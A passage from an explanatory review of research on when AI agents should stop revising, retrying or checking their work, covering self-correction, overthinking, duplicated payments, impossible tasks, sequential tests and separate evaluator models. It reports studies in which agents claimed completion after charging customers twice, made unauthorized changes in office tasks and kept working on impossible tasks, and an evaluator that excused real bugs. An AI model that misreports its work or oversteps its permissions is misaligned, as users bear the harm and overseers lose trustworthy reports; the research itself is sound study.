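| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes/no reading questions) | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 points |

The larger model repaired errors at the same rate and spoiled far fewer correct answers, but revision still lowered its accuracy because it started above its limit. As models improve, revision has fewer mistakes to fix and more correct answers to spoil, so *d* must keep falling for the same loop to stay useful.

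Some of these gains and losses may come from answer formatting rather than reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated changes in content from changes in format, such as when a grading program can read the second answer but not the first. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, format accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems, so its large gain could partly come from formatting.

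### Reasoning past the right answer

A reasoning model can also abandon a correct result before it gives its answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut models' written reasoning at every line break and made them answer from what they had so far. They called the reasoning after a model reached the correct answer verbose overthinking if the model kept that answer, and harmful overthinking if it ended on a wrong one.

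Qwen3's final answers were correct on 58.3% of the AIME 2025 competition problems. Stopping each chain of reasoning as soon as it reached the correct answer would have raised this to 91.7% and cut the average number of steps from 373 to 30. The 33-point difference comes entirely from problems where the model reached the correct answer but didn't end with it.

Stopping at the first correct point requires already knowing the answer. A model that wavers between several candidates is also likely to land on the right one at some stage, so the 91.7% includes some lucky guesses. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because in tests with images, harmful overthinking was about twice as common on open questions as on multiple-choice ones, where a lucky guess is easier.

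The image models continued too long on some questions, but applying a simple patience rule to every question did not solve the problem. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the models once their answer had stayed the same for five steps, the reasoning was about half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which a model lost a correct answer rose from 10% to 18%. Some chains that drift away from the right answer later return to it, and the rule stopped them before they did.

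Long reasoning and wrong answers often occur together, but this is weaker evidence that the extra reasoning does harm. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 chains of reasoning by a small Nemotron model and found that accuracy fell steadily with length. Hard problems produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this pattern could appear even if the extra reasoning helped. But among chains of similar length, the wrong ones contained more recalculation and self-contradiction.

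Extra reasoning can also make a check less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions to math problems from the GSM-Plus dataset. It was right 96.0% of the time when it had to give its verdict within 10 tokens (short pieces of text), but 85.5% when it could use 8,192. With more room, it tended to follow the solution's plausible steps and accept the wrong answer at the end. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, more reasoning raised another small model's accuracy from 71% to 95%. Because the effect varies by task, anyone who limits a judge's reasoning has to test the limit on the task at hand.

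### Actions that take effect twice

Keep-best can restore an earlier patch, but it can't undo a sent email or a payment. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied what agents do when a request to an outside service, such as charging a customer's card, times out. Sometimes the charge has gone through and only the confirmation is missing. The timeout is then a false failure, and if the agent tries again, it charges the customer twice.

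Li ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes. When an agent could look up whether the first request had taken effect, the strongest models almost always did, and they duplicated an action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was delayed, the lookup found nothing, so the agents tried again. The delayed request then arrived, and the action happened twice in 56% of episodes.

Better checking can't remove this error unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. Suppose an agent always retries within ten minutes if it finds no trace of its request. This is right if the request was lost, but a request that is delayed long enough will look the same and take effect twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request and reuses when it retries. The service carries out only one request with that label. When every service accepted these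 keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The order was complete, but the customer had paid twice, so the false failure had led to a false success.

Agents can cause side effects even when they aren't retrying. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. Each further action gives an agent another chance to make such a change, though these figures don't measure the harm of late stopping by itself because they include changes made on the way to the goal.

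### Tasks that no attempt will solve

The case for stopping is strongest when *V* is negative from the start. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 such tasks by taking solvable ones and removing the tools that every successful agent had used. A human check of 283 tasks found that about 94% had become impossible. The researchers told nine models to first judge whether each task was feasible and stop if it wasn't. GPT-5.5 continued anyway on 23.5% of the tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%.

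A model could score perfectly on that measure by refusing everything, so it also matters how often agents give up on tasks they could solve. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured both errors on planning problems. The agents recognized an unsolvable problem in 32 of 360 attempts and wrongly declared a solvable one impossible in 1 of 1,440. They could have given up much more often before wrongly giving up became a comparable problem.

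Repeated failure is useful evidence even when nobody knows whether a task is possible. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs on each of those tasks and succeeded in 10 of 664 runs, or 1.5%. In the running example, an attempt costs 2% of the value of correct work, so a ninth attempt would not have been worth making even with a perfect checker.

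Agents can sometimes recognize a failing run before it ends. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software issues and a simulated warehouse. They replayed each run step by step, asking the same model how much more budget it would need or whether success had become impossible. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points.

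Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a run. If 40% of runs fail, all runs cost the same, and the rule saves 28% of the cost of failed runs, it saves 11% of the cost of an average run. Giving up 1.6 percentage points of success is then worth it only if a run costs more than about 14% of the value of a success. The top of both ranges gives a similar figure, 16%. When runs are cheap and tasks are valuable, it is better to let failing runs finish.

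The savings are also limited because the warnings come late. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues found that nearly all the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need, and that weaker models underestimated it more than stronger ones.

Giving up is more valuable when another task can use the attempts it frees. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, considers a fixed budget of attempts shared among many problems. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that attempt *k* + 1 is the first to succeed is

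*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that the sixteenth attempt is the first to succeed is about 0.002% when *p* is 0.5, because an earlier attempt has almost certainly succeeded. It is 2.4% when *p* is 1/16 and 0.1% when *p* is 0.001, so the extra attempts should go to problems of medium difficulty. Bae found at least 13 papers whose methods give the most attempts to the hardest problems, which works well only when the budget is large enough to solve most of those problems.

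To give up on the right problems, a system needs information about which ones are hopeless. Bae tested this on mathematics problems with Pythia-1.4B, an old and weak model, allowing an average of 16 attempts per problem. Taking the unsolved problems in turn solved 14% of them. A method that favoured problems a related model had already solved reached 27%. Without such a record, no method did better than taking turns. On easier problems with a newer model, an imperfect record lowered the same method's solve rate by up to 4.2 percentage points, because the method withheld attempts from the few hard problems that remained.

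False successes undermine this approach too. When the checker accepted 2% of wrong answers, the gain on the hard problems shrank by about 40%, and at 5% it almost disappeared. Hopeless problems produce so many wrong answers that the checker soon accepts one, and the problem leaves the queue marked as solved.

### Four conditions that decide which mistake is worse

The choice between stopping and continuing depends on whether the agent can keep its best result, how often revisions do damage, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and whether the task is solvable. One comparison covers all four. If stopping means delivering the current work, turning wrong work into correct work gains 1 + *h*. Let *e* be the expected harm from the side effects of another round. The net gain from one more revision is then

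(1 + *h*)[(1 − *b*)*r* − *bd*] − *c* − *e*

The table uses *h* = 1 and *c* = 0.02, as in the running example.

| Situation | *b* | *r* | *d* | *e* | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary revision | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | +0.18 |
| The same, with keep-best and a perfect judge | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | +0.28 |
| Revisions that often spoil correct work | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.22 |
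| Ordinary revision with a 20% risk of an irreversible harm of size 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | −0.02 |

In the first two rows, stopping too early is the worse mistake. A judge that ranks the versions badly can move an agent from the second row to the third. The last two rows have the same small loss, but the risks differ. On an unsolvable task, the agent wastes a little computation every round until it recognizes the problem or runs out of budget. With an irreversible action, most rounds do no harm, but one in five does damage equal to the value of correct work.

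## How much evidence a decision to stop should require

Let *q* be the probability that the current work is correct, given every check so far. Delivering the work pays *q* − (1 − *q*)*h* on average, and letting the process run on is worth *V*. Delivering is therefore the better choice once

*q* ≥ (*V* + *h*)/(1 + *h*)

In a single-shot task *V* is 0, so with *h* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the agent should deliver anything that is more likely right than wrong. In a loop the threshold rises with *V*. Written as odds, the same condition is

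*q*/(1 − *q*) ≥ (*V* + *h*)/(1 − *V*)

Before a loop stops, the odds that the work is correct should at least equal the harm a false success does in that loop divided by the harm a false failure does. If a false success is twelve times as harmful, those odds should be at least twelve to one.

The probability *q* is an average over all work that gives the stopping rule the same evidence, so after three passing tests, a correct login patch and one that ignores expired sessions have the same *q*. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which studies how long agents should keep acquiring tools, proves the general rule that stopping is optimal exactly when its average advantage over continuing, across all situations with the same observed features, is zero or greater.

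### Adding a second check

In the running example (*p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, *h* = 1, *c* = 0.02), one "done" raises the probability that the work is correct from 30% to 79%. The threshold is 50% for a single attempt and about 76% in the loop, where *V* is 0.53, so with only this checker, the agent should stop at the first "done" in both cases.

Suppose the agent can also use a second check that costs 0.01, has the same error rates as the first, and makes its mistakes independently. The agent runs it only after the first check returns "done" and delivers only if both checks accept. An attempt then has a 0.243 chance of being correct and passing both checks, and a 0.007 chance of being wrong and passing both. The average cost per attempt is 0.02 for the attempt itself plus 0.01 × 0.34 for the second check, or 0.0234.

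With the second check, a single attempt is worth 0.243 − 0.007 − 0.0234, or 0.21, up about 0.03 from 0.18. Dividing that by the 0.25 chance that an attempt ends the loop gives the loop's value, 0.85, up 0.32 from 0.53.

The gains differ so much because only the loop can replace rejected work. Out of 1,000 attempts, the second check rejects 63 of the 70 wrong ones that passed the first check, but also 27 of the 270 correct ones, which a single-shot task cannot replace.

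With *V* at 0.85, the loop's threshold is about 93%. One "done" gives 79% confidence, which is enough to deliver a single attempt but not enough to stop the loop. Two give 97%, which is enough for both. Suppose the second check breaks down after a first "done". If the agent has no limit on attempts and the second check will work for the next one, it should discard the work and start again, because delivering the work has an expected value of 0.59 and starting again has an expected value of 0.85.

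More checks help up to a point, and the loop benefits from more of them than the single attempt does. The table assumes that each further check uses the same resources and has the same error rates, and that a result must pass every check.

| Checks required | Confidence at delivery | Value of a single attempt | Value of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 79.4% | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.21 | 0.85 |
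| 3 | 99.7% | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 99.96% | 0.17 | 0.86 |

The second check can also make a loop worth running when it wasn't with one check. An agent that gets only 5% of its attempts right had a *V* of −0.5 with one check, so giving up was better. With two checks, its *V* is 0.19.

Nobody knows *V* exactly, but a rough estimate is often good enough. Here, any *V* between 0.59 and 0.94 puts the threshold between 79% and 97%, so it takes two "done" signals to justify stopping. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* makes a similar point about its own estimates, which is that an error matters when it reverses a decision, whatever its size.

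### When another check is worth its price

On average, a check doesn't raise confidence. In the example, the work is 79% likely to be correct after one "done". A second check accepts it 74% of the time, which raises the probability to 97%, and rejects it 26% of the time, which lowers the probability to 30%, so the average stays at 79%. The check is useful because the agent acts differently on work that is 30% likely to be correct.

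*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) presents a method based on this principle for agents that act on stored information. Suppose an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago. If it is mailing printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than the occasional mistake. If it is shipping something valuable, it should check first. The stored address is equally reliable in both cases, so a confidence score for the address isn't enough to decide whether to check it.

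Wang and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, as the harm of a mistake increases, the best decision changes from acting at once, to checking first, to declining without a check. If the harm is large enough and the check is fallible, running the check is pointless because even a favourable result wouldn't justify acting.

The running example has the same three ranges. After a first "done" in a single attempt, the agent should deliver the work immediately if *h* is below about 0.5, because either it would deliver even if a second check rejected the work, or the check would save too little to be worth running. If *h* is between about 0.5 and 34, the agent should run the second check. If *h* is above 34, it should discard the work without a second check.

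In a test on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, Wang and colleagues' method spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and both had a harmful-approval rate of 0%. A baseline that ran every available check spent more than either and still had a harmful-approval rate of 24%, so an agent that runs more checks still needs a sound rule for when to act on their results. On the app tasks of AppWorld, a simplified version of the method saved 21%, but it succeeded at slightly fewer tasks and allowed safe actions slightly less often.

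How much to spend on a check also depends on *V*. In the running example, after a first "done", a second check is worth up to 0.11 in a single attempt and up to 0.25 in the loop. Since 0.25 is about twelve times the cost of a new attempt, a developer could reasonably use a checker that is much more expensive than the agent.

This all assumes that the second check adds information. If it accepts everything the first accepted, two "done" signals still give 79% confidence, and the loop's value falls slightly, from 0.53 to 0.52, because the second check uses resources. An intermediate case is more realistic, since AI judges share many of their errors. If the second check accepts half, instead of a tenth, of the wrong work that the first accepted, the loop is worth 0.66. That is still a useful gain, but the same check adds less than 0.01 to the value of a single attempt.

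### Lowering the threshold as attempts run out

*V* shrinks as the budget runs out, so the threshold should fall too. The numbers for the loop with two checks follow.

| Attempts left after this one | *V* | Confidence needed to deliver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.21 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.65 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 90% |
| No limit | 0.85 | 93% |

If the second check is unavailable for one piece of work, a single "done" is enough to stop with four attempts left but not with five. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary for clinical trials also starts strict and relaxes, but it is designed to limit the overall rate of false positives, while this threshold comes from comparing payoffs.

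Tasks still in the loop after earlier attempts are mostly hard, so lowering the threshold doesn't make a late "done" more trustworthy. If the agent gets a task right 5% of the time, one "done" signal gives only 32% confidence, which isn't enough even on the last attempt, while two signals give 81%.

The falling threshold also assumes that the agent loses its current work if it continues. If the agent can store that work, its threshold need not fall until the last attempt.

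### Wald's sequential test

Requiring two checks to both accept the work is a simple way to reach a high threshold, but it wastes some evidence. If the first check accepts and the second rejects, the results cancel out, and a third check might settle the question. The agent can use Wald's sequential probability ratio test to decide when to run another check and when it has enough evidence.

After each result, the test calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the work is correct, divided by their probability if the work is wrong. The ratio starts at 1. In the running example, each "done" multiplies it by *t*/*f*, or 9, and each "not done" multiplies it by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*), or 1/9. The test accepts the work when the ratio reaches an upper boundary, rejects it when the ratio reaches a lower one, and otherwise continues.

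The boundaries depend on the error rates that the user will tolerate. In a loop, the user should usually tolerate fewer false successes than false failures. Suppose the limits are 1% of wrong work accepted and 20% of correct work rejected. Wald's formulas then give

upper boundary = (1 − 0.20)/0.01 = 80

lower boundary = 0.20/(1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.2

A first "not done" lowers the ratio to 0.11, so the test rejects the work at once. Two "done" signals raise it to 81, so the test accepts. If a "not done" follows a "done", the ratio returns to 1 and the agent checks again.

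The actual error rates differ slightly from the targets because the ratio jumps past the boundaries. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, derives exact rates for tests like this one, where every result multiplies or divides the ratio by the same number. For this test, the rates are 1.1% for false successes and 11% for false failures. The notes also prove that the chance of accepting wrong work is never more than one divided by the upper boundary. A user can keep that chance at or below 1% by setting the boundary at 100, which here requires three more "done" signals than "not done" signals.

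The test needs an average of 2.1 checks when the work is correct and 1.2 when it is wrong. A test with a fixed number of checks would need four to match or improve on both error rates.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this advantage is the largest possible. Any other test whose two error rates are no higher needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test therefore cannot use fewer observations on average for wrong work, even if it uses more for correct work.

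The theorem concerns averages, so a particular test can still run for a long time. It also assumes two hypotheses, known probabilities for each result under both, and results that are independent and identically distributed. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy with agents. Running the login suite three times on the same patch would raise the calculated ratio to 729 and the confidence to 99.7%, although the second and third runs add no evidence.

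Wald's error rates also don't determine how likely the accepted work is to be correct, because that depends on *p*. A ratio of 81 gives 97% confidence if the agent is normally right 30% of the time, but 81% if it is right 5% of the time. The upper boundary is the odds required by the confidence threshold divided by the odds before any check. In the two-check loop, the required odds are about 12.4 and the starting odds are 3 to 7, so the boundary is about 29.

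If each further check of the same work subtracts 0.01 from the loop's value, using Wald's test instead of requiring consecutive acceptances raises that value slightly. The value rises from 0.850 to 0.854 when the test requires two more "done" than "not done" signals, and from 0.876 to 0.888 when it requires three more. In this example, most of the benefit comes from demanding more evidence rather than from the exact order of the checks.

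### Scores that depend on one another

When a verifier rates each step of an agent's long task, its scores are rarely independent, because each is based on mostly the same history. One misleading step can therefore affect many scores. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that accounts for this dependence.

They first collect complete runs and label each as successful or unsuccessful. For every step, they train a simple classifier to estimate the chance of eventual success from all the scores so far. Adjusting this estimate for the overall success rate gives an estimated likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of scores, so the method doesn't have to multiply them as if they were independent. They then use a separate set of labelled runs to set the boundary.

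In its basic form, the test flags runs that are likely to fail and limits how often it flags a run that would have succeeded. Such false failures are usually the less harmful error in a loop with a high *V*. But Sadhuka and colleagues note that one can swap the two hypotheses. The test would then declare success early and limit how often it does so for a run that is going to fail.

The guarantee holds however many times the scores are checked, so it avoids the problem that repeated checks cause in clinical trials. But by Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, limiting false successes to 5% of unsuccessful runs with 95% confidence requires at least 59 labelled unsuccessful runs, and a 1% limit requires at least 299. New runs must also resemble the labelled ones, so changing the model or type of task may require new labels.

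Across six data sets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failing runs than the alternatives tested. On one data set, stopping the flagged runs kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. No boundary can help if the scores have the same distribution in successful and failing runs.

A sequential test can also produce high confidence in a wrong answer. *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to a model's two most frequent answers and stops sampling when one clearly dominates. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) also stops at a likelihood ratio set by the required confidence. Both establish only which answer the model gives most often. If a model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time, more samples only make the test more likely to select the wrong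 one.

### Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu's single threshold

Some newer stopping rules use a quality score instead of a verdict. For example, Hammar and colleagues derived a single stopping threshold for their program-rewriting loop. A program scores 0 if it fails its tests; otherwise, its score depends on how much time and memory it uses.

The proof relies on two patterns in the data. A better current program tends to lead to a better next one, but the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. The advantage of continuing therefore shrinks as the score rises, so each round has a threshold score above which the loop should stop. Thresholds can't increase from one round to the next, because having fewer rounds left never makes continuing more valuable.

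The thresholds can't decrease either, because the loop keeps its best program. If a score is high enough to stop in the next round, one more rewrite can't lower it, so the loop would stop right after that rewrite however many rounds remained. The loop should therefore stop at this score now too, so the thresholds are equal.

Hammar and colleagues estimated these patterns from 50 programming tasks and tested the rule on 50 others, with up to ten rounds per task. They used three models (Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1) and four different weights for quality relative to cost. In all twelve combinations of model and weight, the threshold rule had a higher average payoff than an earlier adaptive rule and than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The best fixed number changed with the weight on quality, so a limit that suits one user may not suit another.

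These payoffs are calculated as if the score were always right, so a wrong program that passes the tests gets full credit for its speed, even if it is fast because it skips part of the work. The loop would store that program, and a correct but slower one could never replace it.

### Weitzman's Pandora's box

Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, from the 1970s, explains more generally why a stored result leads to a fixed threshold. A player pays to open each of several boxes containing random rewards, and may stop at any time and take the best reward found. When all the boxes are alike, she should stop once her best reward reaches the fair-cap value *τ*, at which the expected improvement from one more box equals its cost.

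Suppose a die roll costs 0.5 and the player may keep her highest roll. If she already has a 4, a 5 would gain her 1 and a 6 would gain her 2. The expected gain is (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5, which equals the price of a roll, so the fair-cap value is 4. She should roll again with a 3 and can stop with a 4, however many rolls she has left.

In the two-check version of the running example, the fair-cap value is 0.85, the same as the unlimited loop's *V*. One more attempt has a 25% chance of producing work that passes both checks, and such work is worth 0.944 on average. If the stored work is worth 0.85, the expected gain from another attempt just offsets the 0.0234 deducted for making it. An agent that can store work it is 79% confident in should therefore try again even if it has only one attempt left, and deliver the stored work if that attempt fails. If trying again would mean losing the work, the agent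 should deliver it with one attempt left.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply Weitzman's rule to language models. They treat generating an answer as opening a box, with the reward model's score as the value inside. The distribution of scores varies by prompt and is unknown beforehand, so their method estimates it from the answers so far. It uses an upper estimate of the fair-cap value, which makes it keep sampling while it has little data.

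Tests of the adaptive rule covered four language models and two reward models on 200 prompts, with 960 answers for each combination. The rule needed 15–35% fewer answers on average to reach the same quality as best-of-N sampling with a fixed number of answers. When both methods had the same average budget, the adaptive rule found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time in most settings, with ties counted as half.

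"Quality" here again means the score itself. A bad answer that the reward model overrates looks like a good box, so the rule stops there. Like the rule for rewriting programs, this method is a sound way to decide how much effort to put into raising a score, but it doesn't account for false success. In the running example, a rule that treated the first "done" as certain would never run the second check, because no result could be better than the one it already had, and the loop would stay at 0.53 instead of reaching 0.85.

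### Stopping rules learned from known answers

A stopping rule can take wrong answers into account by learning from cases where the correct answer is known. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) trained one to decide when a reasoning model should stop thinking. They interrupted each chain of reasoning after every paragraph, made the model answer, and compared that answer with the correct one. The rule learned to maximize accuracy minus a penalty for each token. In use, its only input is the model's internal state, from which it estimates whether more reasoning is worthwhile.

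Ehab and colleagues prove that a fixed confidence threshold can do arbitrarily worse than this kind of comparison, even if the confidence is exactly right. Suppose two chains of reasoning are equally common, and each has a 10% chance of being correct if stopped now. If continued, the first will reach the right answer in one step, while the second will run for 50 steps and still be wrong. A correct answer scores 1, and each step subtracts 0.02. Continuing the first chain and stopping the second scores 0.54 on average. Because both chains have the same confidence, a fixed threshold either stops both, which scores 0.10, or continues both, which scores −0.01.

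On one 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the rule saved most on the easier problems.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, OS-Pruner | Average tokens, full reasoning | Average tokens, OS-Pruner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.0% | 1,219 | 496 |
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 78.1% | 3,377 | 1,325 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 48.0% | 47.1% | 9,873 | 9,190 |

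The rule did worse on a model already trained to reason briefly. It cut the tokens used on AIME by more than half, but accuracy fell from 44.4% to 36.9%. Those figures come from the setting with the best combined score for length and accuracy. A lower penalty per token would make the rule stop later.

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) taught a small model when to stop asking a patient questions and make a diagnosis. They looked for moments when one question and its answer raised a separate diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%. They then replaced that exchange with a less useful one, which left the success rate below 30%. For training, they labeled the original conversation "stop" and the altered one "continue", and included a written reason for each decision.

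Successful conversations are often long, so a model trained on ordinary examples learned to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. Training with the pairs taught it to stop when the decisive information arrived. Liu and colleagues' method did better than always asking a fixed number of questions equal to the method's average, and it kept a smaller advantage on skin conditions that weren't in its training data. The written reasons made stopping decisions steadier across a conversation, but in a direct test on original and altered conversations, the model with them was right 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the model without them.

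Both learned rules can represent a false success, because their training labels come from known answers instead of a checker's score. But both give a wrong answer zero reward, which amounts to setting *h* to 0 and makes the confidence threshold equal to *V*. If *V* is 0.6, an agent should stop at 60% confidence when *h* is 0, but at 80% when *h* is 1. An optional extra stage of Liu and colleagues' training also rewarded stopping whenever the success rate was at least 50%. That threshold is right for a single attempt with *h* = 1, but too low if another question is likely to settle the diagnosis.

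### A minimum number of rounds

*TUMIX* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler safeguard against stopping early, which is to require at least two rounds of answers. In each round, 15 agents that use different combinations of reasoning, code and web search see all the previous answers and write new ones. After the two required rounds, a language model decides when the answers are good enough to stop.

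Chen and colleagues set a minimum number of rounds because the judging model tended to be overconfident. When the minimum was one round, the judge ended some discussions that would have improved, and accuracy fell. With a minimum of two, the system came close to the best accuracy of unlimited refinement while using 49% of the model calls, including the judge's.

Stopping too late was also a risk. On GPQA, the agents' average accuracy rose from the first round to the second and later declined. On all three benchmarks, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell with further rounds, because agents abandoned correct answers as they converged. Their growing agreement is weak evidence of correctness, since each has read what the others wrote.

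The judge doesn't treat a numerical score as the truth, but the stopping rule includes no estimate of how often the judge is wrong, so it can't calculate *q* or compare it with a threshold. Instead, the rule requires at least two rounds. This prevents the judge from ending the process after the first round, when continuing is most valuable, but adds an unnecessary round on easy questions. After the second round, a false success can end the process as easily as it could without the minimum.

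## Checks and safeguards around the decision to stop

A minimum number of rounds can delay a false success, but it doesn't improve the checker. Other safeguards lower *f*, add a check that makes different mistakes from the first, or let someone reopen the work after a stop. Who controls the stop also matters, because a party that gains from approval will want to stop sooner than the people who bear the consequences of mistakes.

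### A second model that decides when to stop

Models tend to accept their own wrong answers, so a simple safeguard is to have a different model decide when to stop. Claude Code's goal mode uses a small, fast model for this, according to Anthropic's guide to the goal command. When this model sends the agent back to work, it gives a reason, which the agent uses as guidance. It can also judge the goal impossible, which ends the loop and records a failure, so the agent doesn't keep working on a task that nobody can solve.

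The second model usually adds negligible cost. But it can't run commands or open files, so its verdict depends only on what the agent has put in the conversation. In the login example, it would read that all three tests passed and end the loop, leaving the expired-session flaw in place. Using a fresh model removes the agent's bias towards its own work, but both models can still be wrong for the same reason, because they rely on the same incomplete evidence.

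The guide therefore recommends a condition with a measurable result and a stated way to prove it, such as a test command that finishes without an error. A user who wants an independent check can instead set up a stop hook, which can run a script after every turn.

### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

The Anthropic engineer whose early judge excused real bugs published the full design of the system in March 2026. A planner turns a short request into a full specification, and a generator builds it one feature at a time. Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it and the evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean and how to test it. One such agreement, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The evaluator gathers its own evidence by opening the running application in a browser, clicking through it as a user would, and testing its interface and database.

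Agreeing on a standard beforehand makes it harder to lower that standard to suit the result, as a stopping boundary does in a clinical trial. But the evaluator also has to apply the standard. Early versions of the evaluator excused bugs and tested only superficially. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. The engineer still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

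The full system's video game maker cost more than 20 times as much to build as the single agent's broken version, but its game was playable, though rough. This is only one comparison, and the full system also had a planner, so the evaluator may account for only part of the improvement. For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent about 20 times, but would still have needed a way to tell which version worked.

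The evaluator became less useful as the generator improved. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped checking each feature separately and had the evaluator test the finished application. Building a music production program this way took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound, so it sent the work back. But on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, the engineer considered the evaluator unnecessary overhead. When *p* is high, there are fewer wrong attempts to catch, but each check costs about the same.

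### Evidence for every claim

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) describes Evidence-Carrying Termination, a method that replaces the evaluator's judgement with a fixed program. For example, a manager might ask an agent for a shop's total sales in March. A trusted list of requirements, which the agent can't edit, specifies the answers the agent must give, the shop and dates the evidence must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. Each tool call produces a receipt that records the data returned, what the data covers, and whether the call succeeded.

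When the agent wants to finish, it submits a certificate. For each answer, this gives the value, the receipts that support it, and the calculation. The program then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this set of receipts;
2. every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras;
3. each cited receipt exists and comes from a successful call;
4. the receipts cover the right shop and dates;
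5. the requirements allow the calculation;
6. repeating the calculation gives the same value.

If the agent has added up February's sales, the certificate fails the fourth check. After any failed check, the program sends the agent the reason and an instruction to continue.

Liu first tested the method on 36 data tasks, each with one sound result and eight deliberately faulty ones, with faults such as a missing answer or a receipt for the wrong date. The program accepted all 36 sound results and none of the 288 faulty ones. A completion critic from existing agent software accepted 252 of the faulty results. A language model that read the full record accepted 56 and also rejected half of the sound results. But Liu chose the faults to match the program's checks, so its perfect score is only weak evidence that it would catch errors nobody anticipated.

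In a second study, agents could continue after a rejection. They worked on 22 new tasks, starting some runs with complete evidence and others with something missing or wrong. Each run allowed up to four decisions and three more tool calls.

| Checker | Premature stops in 66 incomplete starts | Supported completions in all 132 runs | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing controller | 40 | 92 | 1.09 |
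| Language model with the full record | 18 | 64 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 1.99 |

The new method used 0.90 more turns per run than the existing controller and cost about a quarter of a cent more. The five additional completions could be due to chance, but the drop from 40 premature stops to none is too large to be explained that way.

Neither method wrongly held back any of the 66 runs that started with complete evidence. If all of those runs ended in supported answers, the new method completed 31 of the incomplete starts and the controller completed 26. The new method therefore replaced 40 false successes with five more correct answers and 35 runs that delivered nothing. It recovered little of the continuation value within its small budget, so its benefit depends mostly on *h*. Without subtracting anything for the extra turns, the method is worth 0.68 per incomplete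 start if *h* = 1 and 0.08 if *h* = 0.

The tasks were synthetic, and all the agents used the same model setup. The method also assumes that the list of requirements is complete and the receipts are accurate. If the requirements for the login task omit expired sessions, the agent can submit a valid certificate for a flawed patch. The method is better suited to answers calculated from records than to open-ended work, because the program has to repeat the calculation.

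### When a cheap check is enough

Expert review and other strong checks are often too expensive to use on every result. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a cheap checker's score to decide when to use a strong one. Their rule accepts work with a high score, rejects work with a low score, and sends the rest to the strong checker, which they assume is always right.

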